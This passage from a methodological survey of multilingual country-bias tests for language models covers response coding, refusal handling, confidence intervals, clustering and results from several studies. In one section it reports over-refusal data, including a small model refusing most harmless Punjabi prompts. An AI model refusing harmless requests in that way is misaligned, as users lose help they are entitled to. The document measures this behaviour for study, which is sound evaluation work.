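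Ki and colleagues also used only facts more recent than the model's training data and dropped every question that the model could answer without the documents. On average, about 24% of the questions remained. Their measure is therefore a good test of a system that searches the web in several languages, but it does not show which country a model assumes from memory.

### Ranking candidate answers

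A model can lean towards a country without naming it in the response. For FIBER, Munis and colleagues look at the probabilities behind the answer. They take a fixed list of candidates for each topic, add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each candidate's tokens, and rank the candidates by the result. Then they check how many answers linked to the query language reach the top ten:

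score = linked answers in the top ten / all linked answers

If four of the eight Italian places reach the top ten for a site in Egypt, the score for that site is 0.5. The topic's score is the average score of all its subjects.

A topic with few candidates can produce a high score by chance. FIBER's capital cities topic covers 58 countries, so it should have about 58 candidates, and a random ranking would put Rome in the top ten about 17% of the time. Books are written in far fewer languages, and if there were 20 candidates, a random ranking would put Italian in the top ten half the time. Three of FIBER's four highest-scoring topics have languages as their answers, and short candidate lists may partly explain their high scores.

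The score also doesn't compare languages. If a model ranks Rome highly whether the question is in Italian, Turkish or English, its Italian score will be high even though the language has no effect. The evaluator can correct both problems by subtracting the score for the same Italian names with the English prompts from the Italian score. FIBER already includes those prompts, but Munis and colleagues use them only to measure accuracy.

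Long names are at a disadvantage because each extra token lowers the name's total probability. A one-token name with a probability of 0.1 outranks a three-token name whose tokens each have a probability of 0.4, since 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 is 0.064. Ki and colleagues avoid this in a similar measure by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For the three-token name, that is the cube root of 0.064, or 0.4.

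Ranking suits open models, whose token probabilities are available, and questions with a closed set of answers. It can detect a shift too weak to change the response, so a high score doesn't mean that users would see a wrong answer. For example, a model can rank "Italian" ninth among Canada's official languages and still answer "English and French".

### What to report

The minimum to report is a four-way table for each model and query language, because readers can calculate every version of the two bias rates from it. The table below gives the counts for Kim and Kim's four small models in the twelve combinations where the home and query countries differ, recovered from the topic results as before. The last column is *Q* / (*H* + *Q*), the query country's share of the responses that match only one country.

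| Model | Query language | Home only | Query only | Both | Neither | Query share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bllossom | Chinese | 7 | 27 | 9 | 27 | 79% |
| Bllossom | Japanese | 22 | 20 | 12 | 16 | 48% |
| Bllossom | English | 3 | 26 | 7 | 34 | 90% |
| Qwen1.5 | Korean | 2 | 20 | 7 | 41 | 91% |
| Qwen1.5 | Japanese | 3 | 28 | 5 | 34 | 90% |
| Qwen1.5 | English | 1 | 34 | 5 | 30 | 97% |
| Rakuten | Korean | 0 | 15 | 8 | 47 | 100% |
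| Rakuten | Chinese | 5 | 29 | 5 | 31 | 85% |
| Rakuten | English | 4 | 36 | 9 | 21 | 90% |
| Llama 3 | Korean | 5 | 24 | 6 | 35 | 83% |
| Llama 3 | Chinese | 7 | 33 | 4 | 26 | 83% |
| Llama 3 | Japanese | 8 | 25 | 7 | 30 | 76% |

Altogether, 151 responses matched the home country, and 84 of them also matched the query country, so more than half of the apparent evidence for model bias fits both countries. Those 84 responses are 21% of the 401 that matched the query country.

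The combinations where the home and query country are the same belong in a separate table with only two counts, matches and non-matches. For Bllossom in Korean, these are 61 and 9. Kim and Kim put these combinations in the main table as equal rates, which can lead readers to interpret them as a tie between two biases.

The evaluator should also publish the number of collisions for each pair of countries, since the four-way table shows only the ones the model answered correctly. If the test covers more than two countries, recording which third country a response matched also helps. For example, when Bllossom gives the American answer in Japanese, the four-way table puts it under "neither", together with wrong answers and refusals. The "neither" group has 372 of the 840 responses, more than the 317 that match only the query country.

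## Counting neutral responses, refusals and unanswerable questions

Kim and Kim put 372 responses in a column headed "None" and describe them as non-answers. They also note that the model bias rate plus the inference bias rate, minus the overlap, plus "None" comes to 100%. The column must therefore consist of all the responses that matched neither the home country nor the query country, including those in which the model did answer.

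Treating the responses in the column as non-answers can lead to mistakes. For the three questions in the topic "Other", which include the one about dialling codes, Kim and Kim write that Rakuten responded only in English. The figures show only that none of its Korean, Chinese or Japanese responses matched the home or query country, which would also be the case if it had given a wrong dialling code.

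The word "neutral" is just as ambiguous. The paper counts a response as neutral if it matches both countries' positions or neither. In the notes to their public dataset, Kim and Kim define a neutral response as one that matches no country's position. If a Korean model answers "UTC+9" in Japanese, the response fits both South Korea and Japan, so it is neutral by the paper's definition but not by the one in the notes.

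### Eight kinds of response

Separate codes avoid these problems. In the examples below, a Korean model receives questions in Japanese, so the home country is South Korea and the query country is Japan.

| Response | Example | How to code it | Answered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits both countries | "UTC+9" as the time zone | Match for both, marked as a collision | Yes |
| Gives a third country's answer | "+1" as the dialling code | No match, but record the third country | Yes |
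| Gives a wrong fact | "Kyoto" as the capital | No match, but note the country if it is clear | Yes |
| Lists several countries | "+82 in South Korea, +81 in Japan" | Record every country and mark the response as a list | Yes |
| Correctly states that no answer exists | "Japan has never had a president" | Match for Japan, if the reference table agrees | Yes |
| States that an AI has no country | "I am an AI and have no country" | Non-answer, with its own code | No |
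| Refuses | "I can't help with that" | Non-answer | No |
| Is empty or irrelevant | A blank reply | Non-answer; repeat the question if the cause was technical | No |

A factually wrong answer can still show which country the model assumed. For example, a model that answers "Kyoto" when asked for the capital has probably answered for Japan. The inference bias rate doesn't count such answers because they don't match the reference answer. Reporting them separately is better than adding them to the rate, because assigning a wrong answer to a country often takes guesswork.

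Responses in which a model says it has no country need their own code because they usually depend on how the question is worded. A model that responds this way to a question about "your country's currency" may answer "What is the national currency?" Rewording is less likely to help when the model refuses because the subject is too sensitive.

A claim that no answer exists can also be false, which makes it a factual error rather than a non-answer. An example is a model's reply that Japan has no emergency number. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) makes the same distinction for mathematics problems, some of which have no solution. When the prompt mentioned this possibility, Gemma-4-31B and two Qwen3 models identified unsolvable problems about equally often in English, French and Greek. But they called more solvable problems unsolvable in French than in English, and still more in Greek. An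 evaluator who accepted every claim that no answer exists would therefore make more errors in some languages than in others.

### Responses that fit more than one code

Many responses combine a disclaimer with an answer, such as "I am an AI and have no country, but in Japan the code is +81." *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual test of medical questions, counts a response as a refusal only if the model explicitly declines and gives no substantive information. Under that rule, the example counts as an answer for Japan, and the evaluator can record the disclaimer separately.

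A program can classify some of the responses, but the order of its checks matters. *Exploring Changes in Nation Perception with Nationality-Assigned Personas in LLMs* (2024) instructed models to reply with the name of a country. The researchers' program looked first for a country name, then for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "cannot", and labelled everything else invalid. Most of the invalid responses named a city, such as Rome or Paris.

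With that order, "I cannot choose between Japan and China" counts as an answer. The list of refusal phrases also includes "ai", which occurs in "Shanghai" and "Mumbai", so a program that doesn't check for whole words would count answers naming those cities as refusals. In a test with several languages, the program would need a list of phrases for each language, or it would find refusals only in English.

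*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) marks a refusal or an empty reply as incorrect if the question has an answer. This rule makes sense for measuring accuracy but may not suit a bias test, because it would group "I can't help with that" with a wrong answer such as "Kyoto", and only the wrong answer suggests a country.

For disputed facts, the evaluator also has to distinguish balanced answers from refusals. Guey and colleagues treated "there is no single inventor" as a substantive answer that presents the credit as disputed. Kim and Kim's study of East Asian disputes used the label "invalid" for refusals, balanced accounts and irrelevant replies alike. Fourteen of GPT-4's 16 responses to the open questions got this label, so readers can't tell whether GPT-4 described both sides or declined to answer.

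Counting neutral responses and refusals together can hide an effect of language. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) had four models write about 60 political issues in English and Chinese, and coded neutral texts and refusals separately. On issues concerning China, Qwen-3's share of neutral texts fell from 58.4% in English to 44.9% in Chinese, while its refusals rose from 1.7% to 5.3%. A combined category would have fallen from 60.1% to 50.2%, hiding the rise in refusals.

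### Dropping questions that most models left unanswered

"Unanswerable" can mean that a question has no valid answer for some country, such as who Japan's first president was. The evaluator can find these questions before the test and either accept "no answer exists" as correct or leave them out for that country. Kim and Kim instead call a question unanswered if models failed to give a meaningful response to it, which they could discover only after the test.

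The researchers recalculated the human-judged bias rates twice, first without five questions that more than three models had left unanswered, then without eight that more than two models had left unanswered. Both inference bias and model bias rose.

| Model and query language | Rate | Matches | Out of 70 | Out of 65 | Out of 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bllossom, Korean | Home and query | 61 | 87% | 94% | 98% |
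| Bllossom, Japanese | Home | 34 | 49% | 52% | 55% |
| Bllossom, Japanese | Query | 32 | 46% | 49% | 52% |
| Llama 3, Chinese | Home | 11 | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Llama 3, Chinese | Query | 37 | 53% | 57% | 60% |
| Rakuten, English | Home | 13 | 19% | 20% | 21% |
| Rakuten, English | Query | 45 | 64% | 69% | 73% |

The number of matches stays the same in every row, and only the number of questions falls. All 32 published rates for the four small models fit this pattern. Dropping five questions raises every rate by about 8% (a factor of 70/65), and dropping eight raises it by about 13% (a factor of 70/62).

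The increase in inference bias rates is not additional evidence of inference bias, although Kim and Kim write that the higher rates reinforce their earlier findings. The model bias rates rose by the same factor, so the ratio between the two is unchanged. For Rakuten in English, the gap grows from 46 to 52 percentage points, but the query country still has about 3.5 times as many matches as the home country.

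The recalculation also seems to contain a mistake. If the matches stayed the same, none of the dropped questions had a match in any combination of model and language. The topic tables for just two combinations show that this is impossible for eight questions.

| Topic | Unmatched, Bllossom in Korean | Unmatched, Rakuten in English | Most they could share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overview | 2 | 1 | 1 |
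| Geography | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Politics | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Military | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Economics | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Society | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Other | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 21 | 7 |

At most seven questions can have been unmatched in both combinations, so at least one of the eight dropped questions had a match in one of them. Kim and Kim should have removed that match from the count along with the question, but they probably divided the old counts by the new totals. The effect on any one rate may be small. If Bllossom lost one match in Korean, its rate would be 60 out of 62, or 97%, instead of 98%.

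Even a correct recalculation would tend to raise the rates. Questions that most models fail to answer have few matches, so removing them shrinks the denominator more than the numerator. One advantage of the method is that every language keeps the same questions, so the responses remain paired.

Before dropping such a question, the evaluator should find out why the models failed. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) did this for a multilingual set of mathematics problems. When most of the strong models failed on a translated problem, the researchers translated it again. They found errors such as "Thursday" in place of "Tuesday", even though people had made the original translations. They also found correct answers that the scoring program had failed to extract. In a bias test, either fault could make a good question look unanswerable in one language.

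### When refusal rates differ by language

Refusals are rare in some tests and very common in others. The eleven models that Guey and colleagues tested in June 2026 refused at most 0.1% of the questions about inventions in every dispute. In *HealMed*, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the open medical questions, or about two out of 3,600. GPT-4o refused 0.44%, and nearly all of those refusals were in Swahili and Zulu.

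*IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test for South Asian languages, found much higher refusal rates for some small models. Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi, and the Qwen and Llama models refused about 22% to 33% in most languages. The language with more refusals can also vary between models. On issues concerning China, Lim and Röttger found that DeepSeek-V3 refused more often in Chinese than in English (3.7% versus 0.5%), while GPT-4o mini refused slightly less often in Chinese (0.9% versus 1.4%).

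How often a model gives no answer also depends on the type of question. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, gave models questions with two options, such as "In which city do I most likely live?" with the options Chicago and Istanbul. When the prompt didn't state the user's country, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names. It failed to answer only about 9% of a set of questions about food, traditions and laws.

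Declining to guess where a user lives is reasonable, but it makes the results hard to interpret. If a model refuses 64% of the questions, it can give the local answer to at most 36%, even if it never chooses the American city. Veselovsky and colleagues also found that GPT-4o refused somewhat less often in the local language than in English. Some of the difference in local answers between languages could therefore come from how often the model answers rather than which country it assumes.

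Dropping the refusals doesn't necessarily solve this, because a model may refuse some kinds of question more than others. Suppose a model answers all 70 questions in Korean and gives South Korea's answer to 40 of them, including all 20 about national identity. In Chinese, it behaves the same way towards China but refuses 20 questions, so the effect of dropping the refusals depends on which questions it refuses.

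| | Korean, no refusals | Chinese, refuses the identity questions | Chinese, refuses 20 it would have got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches with the query country | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Share of all responses | 57% | 29% | 57% |
| Share of answered responses | 57% | 40% | 80% |

If the model refuses the identity questions, the Chinese rate is too low even after the evaluator drops the refusals. If it refuses questions it would have got wrong, dropping them makes the model look more influenced by Chinese than by Korean. Comparing only the questions that the model answered in both languages solves both problems. The model then matches the query country on 20 of the 50 remaining questions in each language in the first case, and on 40 of 50 in the second.

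This comparison leaves out the questions the model refused. If those are mostly about national identity, the evaluator learns little about the subject where the language might matter most.

### How much the missing answers could matter

When the evaluator doesn't know what a model would have answered, they can calculate bounds on the rate. They get the lower bound by assuming that none of the missing answers would have matched the query country, and the upper bound by assuming that all of them would have.

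For Llama 3 in Chinese, 37 of the 70 responses matched China and 26 matched neither China nor the United States. The inference bias rate is therefore between 37/70 (53%) and 63/70 (90%). The same calculation for the home country, the United States, gives 11/70 (16%) to 37/70 (53%). Even if all 26 unmatched responses had matched the United States, the American answers would only have equalled the Chinese ones in number.

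Few of the other results are as secure. In the twelve combinations where the home and query countries differ, the query country would stay ahead in the worst case only for Qwen1.5 and Rakuten in English. For Llama 3 in Japanese, the query country leads by 32 matches to 15, but the 30 unmatched responses could reverse the order.

GPT-4's results show why this matters for comparisons between languages.

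| Query language | Matches with the query country | Unmatched responses | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 37 | 28 | 53% to 93% |
| Chinese | 14 | 50 | 20% to 91% |
| Japanese | 40 | 27 | 57% to 96% |
| English | 36 | 34 | 51% to 100% |

GPT-4 seems to follow the query language much less in Chinese than in Japanese, but the two ranges overlap between 57% and 91%, so the true rate could be higher in Chinese. Kim and Kim report that GPT-4 often replied that it was an AI without a country, but not how often it did so in each language. The low Chinese rate could reflect more of these replies, more factual errors or a real difference in which country GPT-4 assumes.

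These bounds are wide because they treat every unmatched response as missing. The evaluator can narrow them by coding non-answers separately and treating only those as missing, since a wrong fact or a third country's answer is still a response. If 6 of Llama 3's 26 unmatched Chinese responses were non-answers, the range would shrink to 53% to 61% (37/70 to 43/70).

### How LocQA handles missing answers

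Mor-Lan and colleagues accept "not applicable" as an answer, but this answer can also be correct for both countries being compared. One question is how many terms the prime minister can serve. Mexico and the United States have no prime minister, so "not applicable" in response to the Spanish version is correct for both and isn't evidence of an American default.

They also examined the 18.2% of responses in which the judge model found no listed answer, a share that ranged from 5% to 51% across models. They attribute these cases to refusals, irrelevant replies and vague replies. However, their judge could select only from the listed answers, so wrong facts and some third-country answers would also be counted in this group. For example, a Hebrew response that gives Britain's emergency number, 999, would match neither the Israeli answer nor the American one.

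Responses without a listed answer lower the score for American bias because they can't contain the American answer. Across the models, the score correlated at 0.80 with the share of responses that contained a listed answer. A model could therefore look less biased by giving fewer definite answers.

To check this, Mor-Lan and colleagues recalculated the scores using only responses with at least one listed answer. The new ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.81 with the old one, where 1 would mean an identical order. The ranking stayed broadly the same, but some models changed places, so small differences in rank mean little.

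The size of the score changes more. Dividing the observed frequency of American answers, 50%, by the 81.8% of responses with a listed answer gives about 61%. Subtracting the expected 26% gives an average score of about 0.35 instead of 0.24. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the remaining questions have the same share of collisions and that the 81.8% applies equally to all languages.

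The measure for countries that share a language counts only responses that match one of those countries, so other responses don't affect the score. A model that answers one question in ten can therefore score the same as one that answers every question.

In the LocQA results, an average of 17.5% of responses listed the American answer alongside a correct local one, while 6.5% replaced the local answer with the American one. Counting lists separately distinguishes them from definite answers. If the evaluator instead split a match equally among the countries in a list, a list of three dialling codes would add a third of a match to each country, and three such lists would look the same as one definite answer for each country.

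### What to report

The evaluator should report the bias rates first for all responses and then for only the responses that answered the question, with each language's non-answer rate beside both. Here is an example for a model that received 70 questions in each of two languages.

| | Japanese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Matches with the query country, all responses | 35/70 (50%) | 28/70 (40%) |
| Matches with the query country, answered responses | 35/65 (54%) | 28/50 (56%) |
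| Non-answers | 5/70 (7%) | 20/70 (29%) |
| Range if the model had answered every question | 50% to 57% | 40% to 69% |

The rate for all responses comes first because it describes what users would receive and doesn't depend on which responses the evaluator drops. In this example, that rate is ten points higher in Japanese than in English, but there is no difference among answered responses. The model may follow the query language equally often in both languages when it answers, but answer less often in English. The evaluator can test this by comparing the two languages on the questions the model answered in both.

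The same figures are needed for the home country, because non-answers lower both rates. A count for each of the eight kinds of response would also let readers who disagree with a coding rule recalculate the rates, for example by treating a list of countries as a non-answer.

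## Estimating how certain a bias rate is

Qwen1.5 gave South Korea's answer to 27 of the 70 questions when asked in Korean, an inference bias rate of 39%. Another 70 questions of the same kind would probably have produced a different rate. A 95% confidence interval indicates the size of this uncertainty. If evaluators repeated the study many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. Kim and Kim report no intervals, but anyone can calculate them from the counts.

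The Wilson interval suits small sets of questions. Its limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of questions and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 27 out of 70, the interval runs from 28% to 50%.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a simpler formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives almost the same result here but is unreliable near 0% and 100%. None of Rakuten's 70 Korean responses matched Japan alone, so the simple formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies there is no uncertainty. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 5%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested both formulas on simulated results with a known true rate. With 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time,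 and it did worse with fewer questions. The Wilson interval stayed close to 95%.

### What the interval leaves out

Both formulas treat the questions as a random sample from a much larger set. Kim and Kim picked theirs by hand, so the interval applies, at best, to questions that the same people might have written in the same way. Another team might choose questions about sport rather than politics and get a rate well outside the interval. An evaluator who wants to describe only these 70 questions doesn't need to account for how they were chosen.

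*GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that models express, separates three sources of variation: which questions are in the set, how responses vary from run to run, and how the evaluator words the prompts and scores the answers. Its intervals cover only the choice of questions. With one response per question, the Wilson interval also covers run-to-run variation, because the count already reflects the randomness in each response. It can't cover variation from prompt wording or scoring, because every question had the same instructions and scoring method.

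That omission can be large. For Qwen1.5 in Korean, the rate was 39% based on human raters' judgments and 31% based on GPT-4o's. Changing the judge moved the rate by eight points, while the interval extends only about eleven points either way.

### Comparing two rates from the same questions

Comparing two rates by checking whether their intervals overlap ignores the pairing. Of Bllossom's 70 Japanese responses, only the 42 that matched a single country can show which country the model favoured. Of these, 22 matched South Korea and 20 matched Japan.

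The exact sign test, also known as the exact form of McNemar's test, uses only these one-country matches. If the model had no preference, each would be like the toss of a fair coin. The test calculates how often *n* tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed counts. If *m* is the smaller count and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*, then

*p* = 2 × [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)] / 2ⁿ

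with *p* now standing for the probability of such a split and never exceeding 1.

| Model and query language | Home only | Query only | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bllossom, Japanese | 22 | 20 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3, Chinese | 7 | 33 | 0.00004 |
| GPT-4, Chinese | 6 | 7 | 1.00 |

Kim and Kim present only Bllossom in Japanese as an exception to inference bias. About 88% of the time, a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as Bllossom's. The data therefore don't show that Bllossom favours South Korea when asked in Japanese, but they don't establish an even split either, because the 95% interval for South Korea's share of the 42 responses runs from 38% to 67%. Chance is not a plausible explanation for Llama 3's result in Chinese.

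Kim and Kim write that GPT-4's answers strongly favor the query language, but in Chinese its one-country matches were nearly even, with 6 for the United States and 7 for China.

The same test can compare two query languages. Suppose a model matches the query country on 40 of 70 questions in Korean and 30 of 70 in Japanese. A test that ignores the pairing gives a *p* of about 0.09. The *p* from the paired test depends on how many questions the model matches in both languages.

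| Matched in both languages | Korean only | Japanese only | Neither | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 0.002 |
| 25 | 15 | 5 | 25 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 0.28 |

In the first row, the model follows Korean on every question where it follows Japanese, and on ten more. In the last row, it never follows both languages on the same question, and the gap of ten questions could easily be luck. Readers can't distinguish these cases from published rates, so evaluators should release the verdict for every question in every language.

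Pairing usually makes a comparison more precise, because a question that is hard in one language tends to be hard in the other. In an example from Miller, two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5, and analysing the differences question by question reduces the variance by a third.

### Repeats and translations are not new questions

The test set of Mor-Lan and colleagues has 2,156 answers but only 44 distinct questions. A model that lacks the facts about parental leave will probably fail that question in several languages and on every repeat, so the tenth failure adds much less information than the first.

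Miller measured the effect on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 items as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points. Allowing for the same problems recurring across languages gave 1.62, which is 1.88 times as large. The 2,500 items therefore gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

Repeated responses can add even less. If *r* is the correlation between responses to the same question, *m* responses give as much information as *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found correlations between 0.59 and 0.95 on a programming test. At those values, five responses give as much information as 1.04 to 1.5 independent ones. Correlations for national facts may differ, but an evaluator can estimate them from a small trial.

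Lowering the temperature makes repeats agree, but Miller shows that it can make the rate less precise. Suppose a model's chance of a match is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At a temperature of zero, the model always matches on questions where that chance was above one half and never matches on the rest. This removes the random variation within each question but triples the variance between questions.

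The remedy is to treat each question, with all its translations and repeats, as one cluster. The clustered standard error is

SE = √(Σ (sum of deviations within a question)²) / *N*

where each deviation is a response's score minus the overall average, and *N* is the total number of responses. Adding up the deviations before squaring them is what makes the difference. Five identical responses with deviation *d* contribute (5*d*)², or 25*d*², whereas five independent ones would contribute 5*d*² on average.

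A bootstrap over questions achieves the same thing by simulation and also works for complicated measures, such as the ratio between two bias rates:

1. Draw 70 questions at random from the 70, allowing repeats, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep every translation and every response that belongs to each question drawn.
3. Recalculate the rate or difference.
4. Do this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

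Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, used this method on 90 short tasks, each in 27 combinations of instruction, source and response language. The models' success rate varied by 11.3 percentage points with the response language, with an interval from 8.3 to 15.6. Drawing single rows instead of whole tasks would have made the interval too narrow. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) gives the same warning and adds that such an analysis supports conclusions only about the questions and wordings in the test.

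In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors and ordinary bootstraps both produced intervals that were too narrow when there was little data. A Bayesian model that estimated how much the clusters differed from one another did better.

### Clustering by dispute

Guey and colleagues had 201,943 decisions about whether a response named a given inventor, but these covered only 20 disputes with claimants they could analyse, so they clustered their standard errors by dispute. They estimate that asking in a claimant's language multiplies the odds of a mention by 1.80, with an interval of 1.33 to 2.43. Clustering by claimant instead gave an interval of 1.32 to 2.45.

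They also repeated the analysis 20 times, leaving out a different dispute each time, and the odds ratio ranged from 1.48 to 1.93. Leaving out one model at a time gave a range of 1.71 to 1.91. Guey and colleagues conclude that no single dispute or model drives the result. That is fair for the direction of the effect but less so for its size, because removing one dispute lowered the odds ratio from 1.80 to 1.48, a reduction of about a third on the logarithmic scale that the analysis uses. That dispute is most likely radio, since it has the largest language effect and the most responses.

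The published intervals for individual inventors don't use clustering. Popov's advantage of 37 points in Russian has an interval of 34 to 39, based on 825 Russian responses from 15 prompts, each put five times to each of 11 models. If the five repeats were always identical, the interval would widen to roughly 31 to 43, which is still far above zero. Meucci's advantage of 6 points in Italian has a published interval of 2 to 9, but on the same assumption it would run from about −1 to 13, which includes zero. Identical repeats are the worst case, so the right interval for Meucci is somewhere between the two.

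### Topics with a handful of questions

Bias rates for individual topics are the most uncertain because they are based on the fewest questions. For one match out of Kim and Kim's two military questions, the Wilson interval runs from 9% to 91%. Even zero matches and two matches are hard to tell apart, because zero is compatible with a true rate as high as 66% and two with a true rate as low as 34%.

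A sign test needs at least six one-country matches to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. If all the matches favour the same country, five give a *p* of 0.06 and six give 0.03. The military category and the "Other" category, which has three questions, both have too few questions to reach the threshold, yet Kim and Kim describe a bias pattern for each model in both.

Results for larger topics are only slightly more certain. Bllossom's economics questions in Japanese split 9 to 3 in favour of South Korea, which Kim and Kim count as model bias, but the *p*-value is 0.15. Society split 8 to 1 for South Korea (*p* = 0.04) and geography 6 to 0 for Japan (*p* = 0.03). These two are the most striking of seven topics, so their low *p*-values are weaker evidence of real differences than they seem.

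In the test set of Mor-Lan and colleagues, the topics of law and of leisure and culture have three questions each. The leisure score depends entirely on questions about football World Cups, family size and the retirement age, so a fourth question could change it considerably. The averages look more certain than they are because thirty-two models answered the questions in many languages.

### How many questions to write

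An evaluator can work out the necessary number of questions in advance. For a paired comparison with one response per question, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

*n* = 7.85 × (*d* − *δ*²) / *δ*²

where *δ* is the smallest difference worth detecting and *d* is the share of questions on which exactly one of the two things being compared gets a match. The constant 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm.

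| Share of questions with exactly one match (*d*) | To detect 20 points | To detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 52 | 228 |
| 45% | 81 | 346 |
| 60% | 110 | 464 |

The exact sign test is slightly stricter, so it needs about 10 to 15 more questions to detect a 20-point difference and more than 20 extra to detect a 10-point difference. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of questions needed, and adding languages or models doesn't reduce that number.

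For the four small models in Kim and Kim's study, *d* averaged 46% where the home and query countries differed. At that level, 70 questions were enough to reliably detect a gap of about 21 points between the two countries. The query country led by at least that much in eleven of the twelve combinations, so the question set was just large enough for the effects in this study. If the true gap had been 10 points, the test would have detected it less than a quarter of the time.

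Collecting more responses per question helps only when a model's answers to the same question vary. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions and highly variable answers, collecting ten responses per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The gain would be far smaller at Kim and Kim's temperature of 0.1.

### Testing many models and languages

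Each test at the 0.05 level has a 5% risk of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of tests. With twelve independent tests and no real effects, it is 46%. Mor-Lan and colleagues scored 32 models in 11 languages other than English, which makes 352 scores. If none of the models had any bias, testing each score separately would still flag about 18 as biased.

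The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so each of twelve tests needs a *p* below 0.0042. Holm's method gives the same protection against false alarms but misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest *p* value with 0.05/12, the next smallest with 0.05/11, and so on, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Both methods remain valid when the tests share questions.

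The choice of correction determines whether one of Kim and Kim's results is significant. Llama 3 in Japanese had 8 matches with the United States alone and 25 with Japan alone, for a *p* of 0.0046. This narrowly fails Bonferroni but passes Holm's method, where it is the eleventh smallest of twelve values and only has to be below 0.025. Under Holm's method, every combination passes except Bllossom in Japanese. Bllossom's society and geography results in Japanese fail both corrections, even when the correction covers only that combination's seven topics.

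To keep an 80% chance of detecting a difference under the Bonferroni threshold for twelve tests, an evaluator needs about 75% more questions than without the correction. The increase is smaller if the evaluator names a few main comparisons before collecting any responses, corrects only for those, and presents all other results as suggestions for a later study.

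## What the tests have found

In June 2025, two studies reached nearly opposite conclusions about how much the query language affects a model's answers. Kim and Kim found that the query language largely determined which country's facts a model gave. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, found that it made little difference to which country's side a model took in historical conflicts. Most later results fall between these two, and the kind of question explains much of the variation.

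### Small models from 2023 and 2024

Kim and Kim tested models released in 2023 and 2024, so their results describe older models. The table gives the percentage of the 70 questions on which human raters matched the response to a country. Where there are two figures, the first is for the query country and the second for the home country.

| Model (home country) | Korean | Chinese | Japanese | English |
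|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bllossom (South Korea) | 87 | 51, 23 | 46, 49 | 47, 14 |
| Qwen1.5 (China) | 39, 13 | 41 | 47, 11 | 56, 9 |
| Rakuten (Japan) | 33, 11 | 49, 14 | 44 | 64, 19 |
| Llama 3 (United States) | 43, 16 | 53, 16 | 46, 21 | 59 |
| GPT-4 (United States) | 53, 24 | 20, 19 | 57, 21 | 51 |

In the twelve combinations where a small model's home country differed from the query country, 48% of responses matched the query country and 18% matched the home country.

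The highest rates for Qwen1.5 and Rakuten are in English, which is neither model's home language. Rakuten gave the American answer to 64% of the English questions but the Japanese answer to 44% of the Japanese ones. The likely reason is that both models had learned more American facts in English than facts about their home countries in their own languages. A preference for the query country wouldn't explain the difference, since both figures measure matches with that country.

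GPT-4's answers matched the United States on only 51% of the English questions, less often than those of Qwen1.5, Rakuten or Llama 3. GPT-4 is unlikely to be worse at recalling American facts than Rakuten, a small Japanese model. GPT-4's replies that it was an AI without a country probably lowered the figure.

The same data show how much more often each model gave its home country's answer when asked in that country's language. Llama 3 gave the American answer to 59% of the questions in English and to 18% on average in the other three languages, a difference of 41 percentage points. The difference was about 30 points for Qwen1.5, Rakuten and GPT-4, and nearly 60 for Bllossom. These differences are large, but they come from prompts that asked about "your country" and demanded a direct answer.

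### American answers in other languages

In a study published in April 2026, Mor-Lan and colleagues asked 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions that named no country. In languages other than English, 50% of responses gave the American answer, compared with the 26% expected from shared answers alone. The average American bias score was therefore 0.24, and scores for individual models ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

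An American answer can appear in a response for several reasons, and Mor-Lan and colleagues sorted the cases by type.

| Type | Example | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion: the American answer appears beside a correct local one | A Korean question about the dialling code brings a list that includes +1 | 17.5% |
| Selection: the model picks a local answer that is also the American one, although other local answers exist | A Spanish question about the emergency number brings "911" | 8.7% |
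| Erasure: the American answer replaces the local one | A French question about when the constitution was signed brings the date of the US Constitution | 6.5% |
| Framing: the model explains the local answer by contrast with the United States | A Spanish question about verb forms brings a comparison with English | 1.4% |

These types add up to about 34%. In the remaining 16% or so, the correct local answer happens to match the American one.

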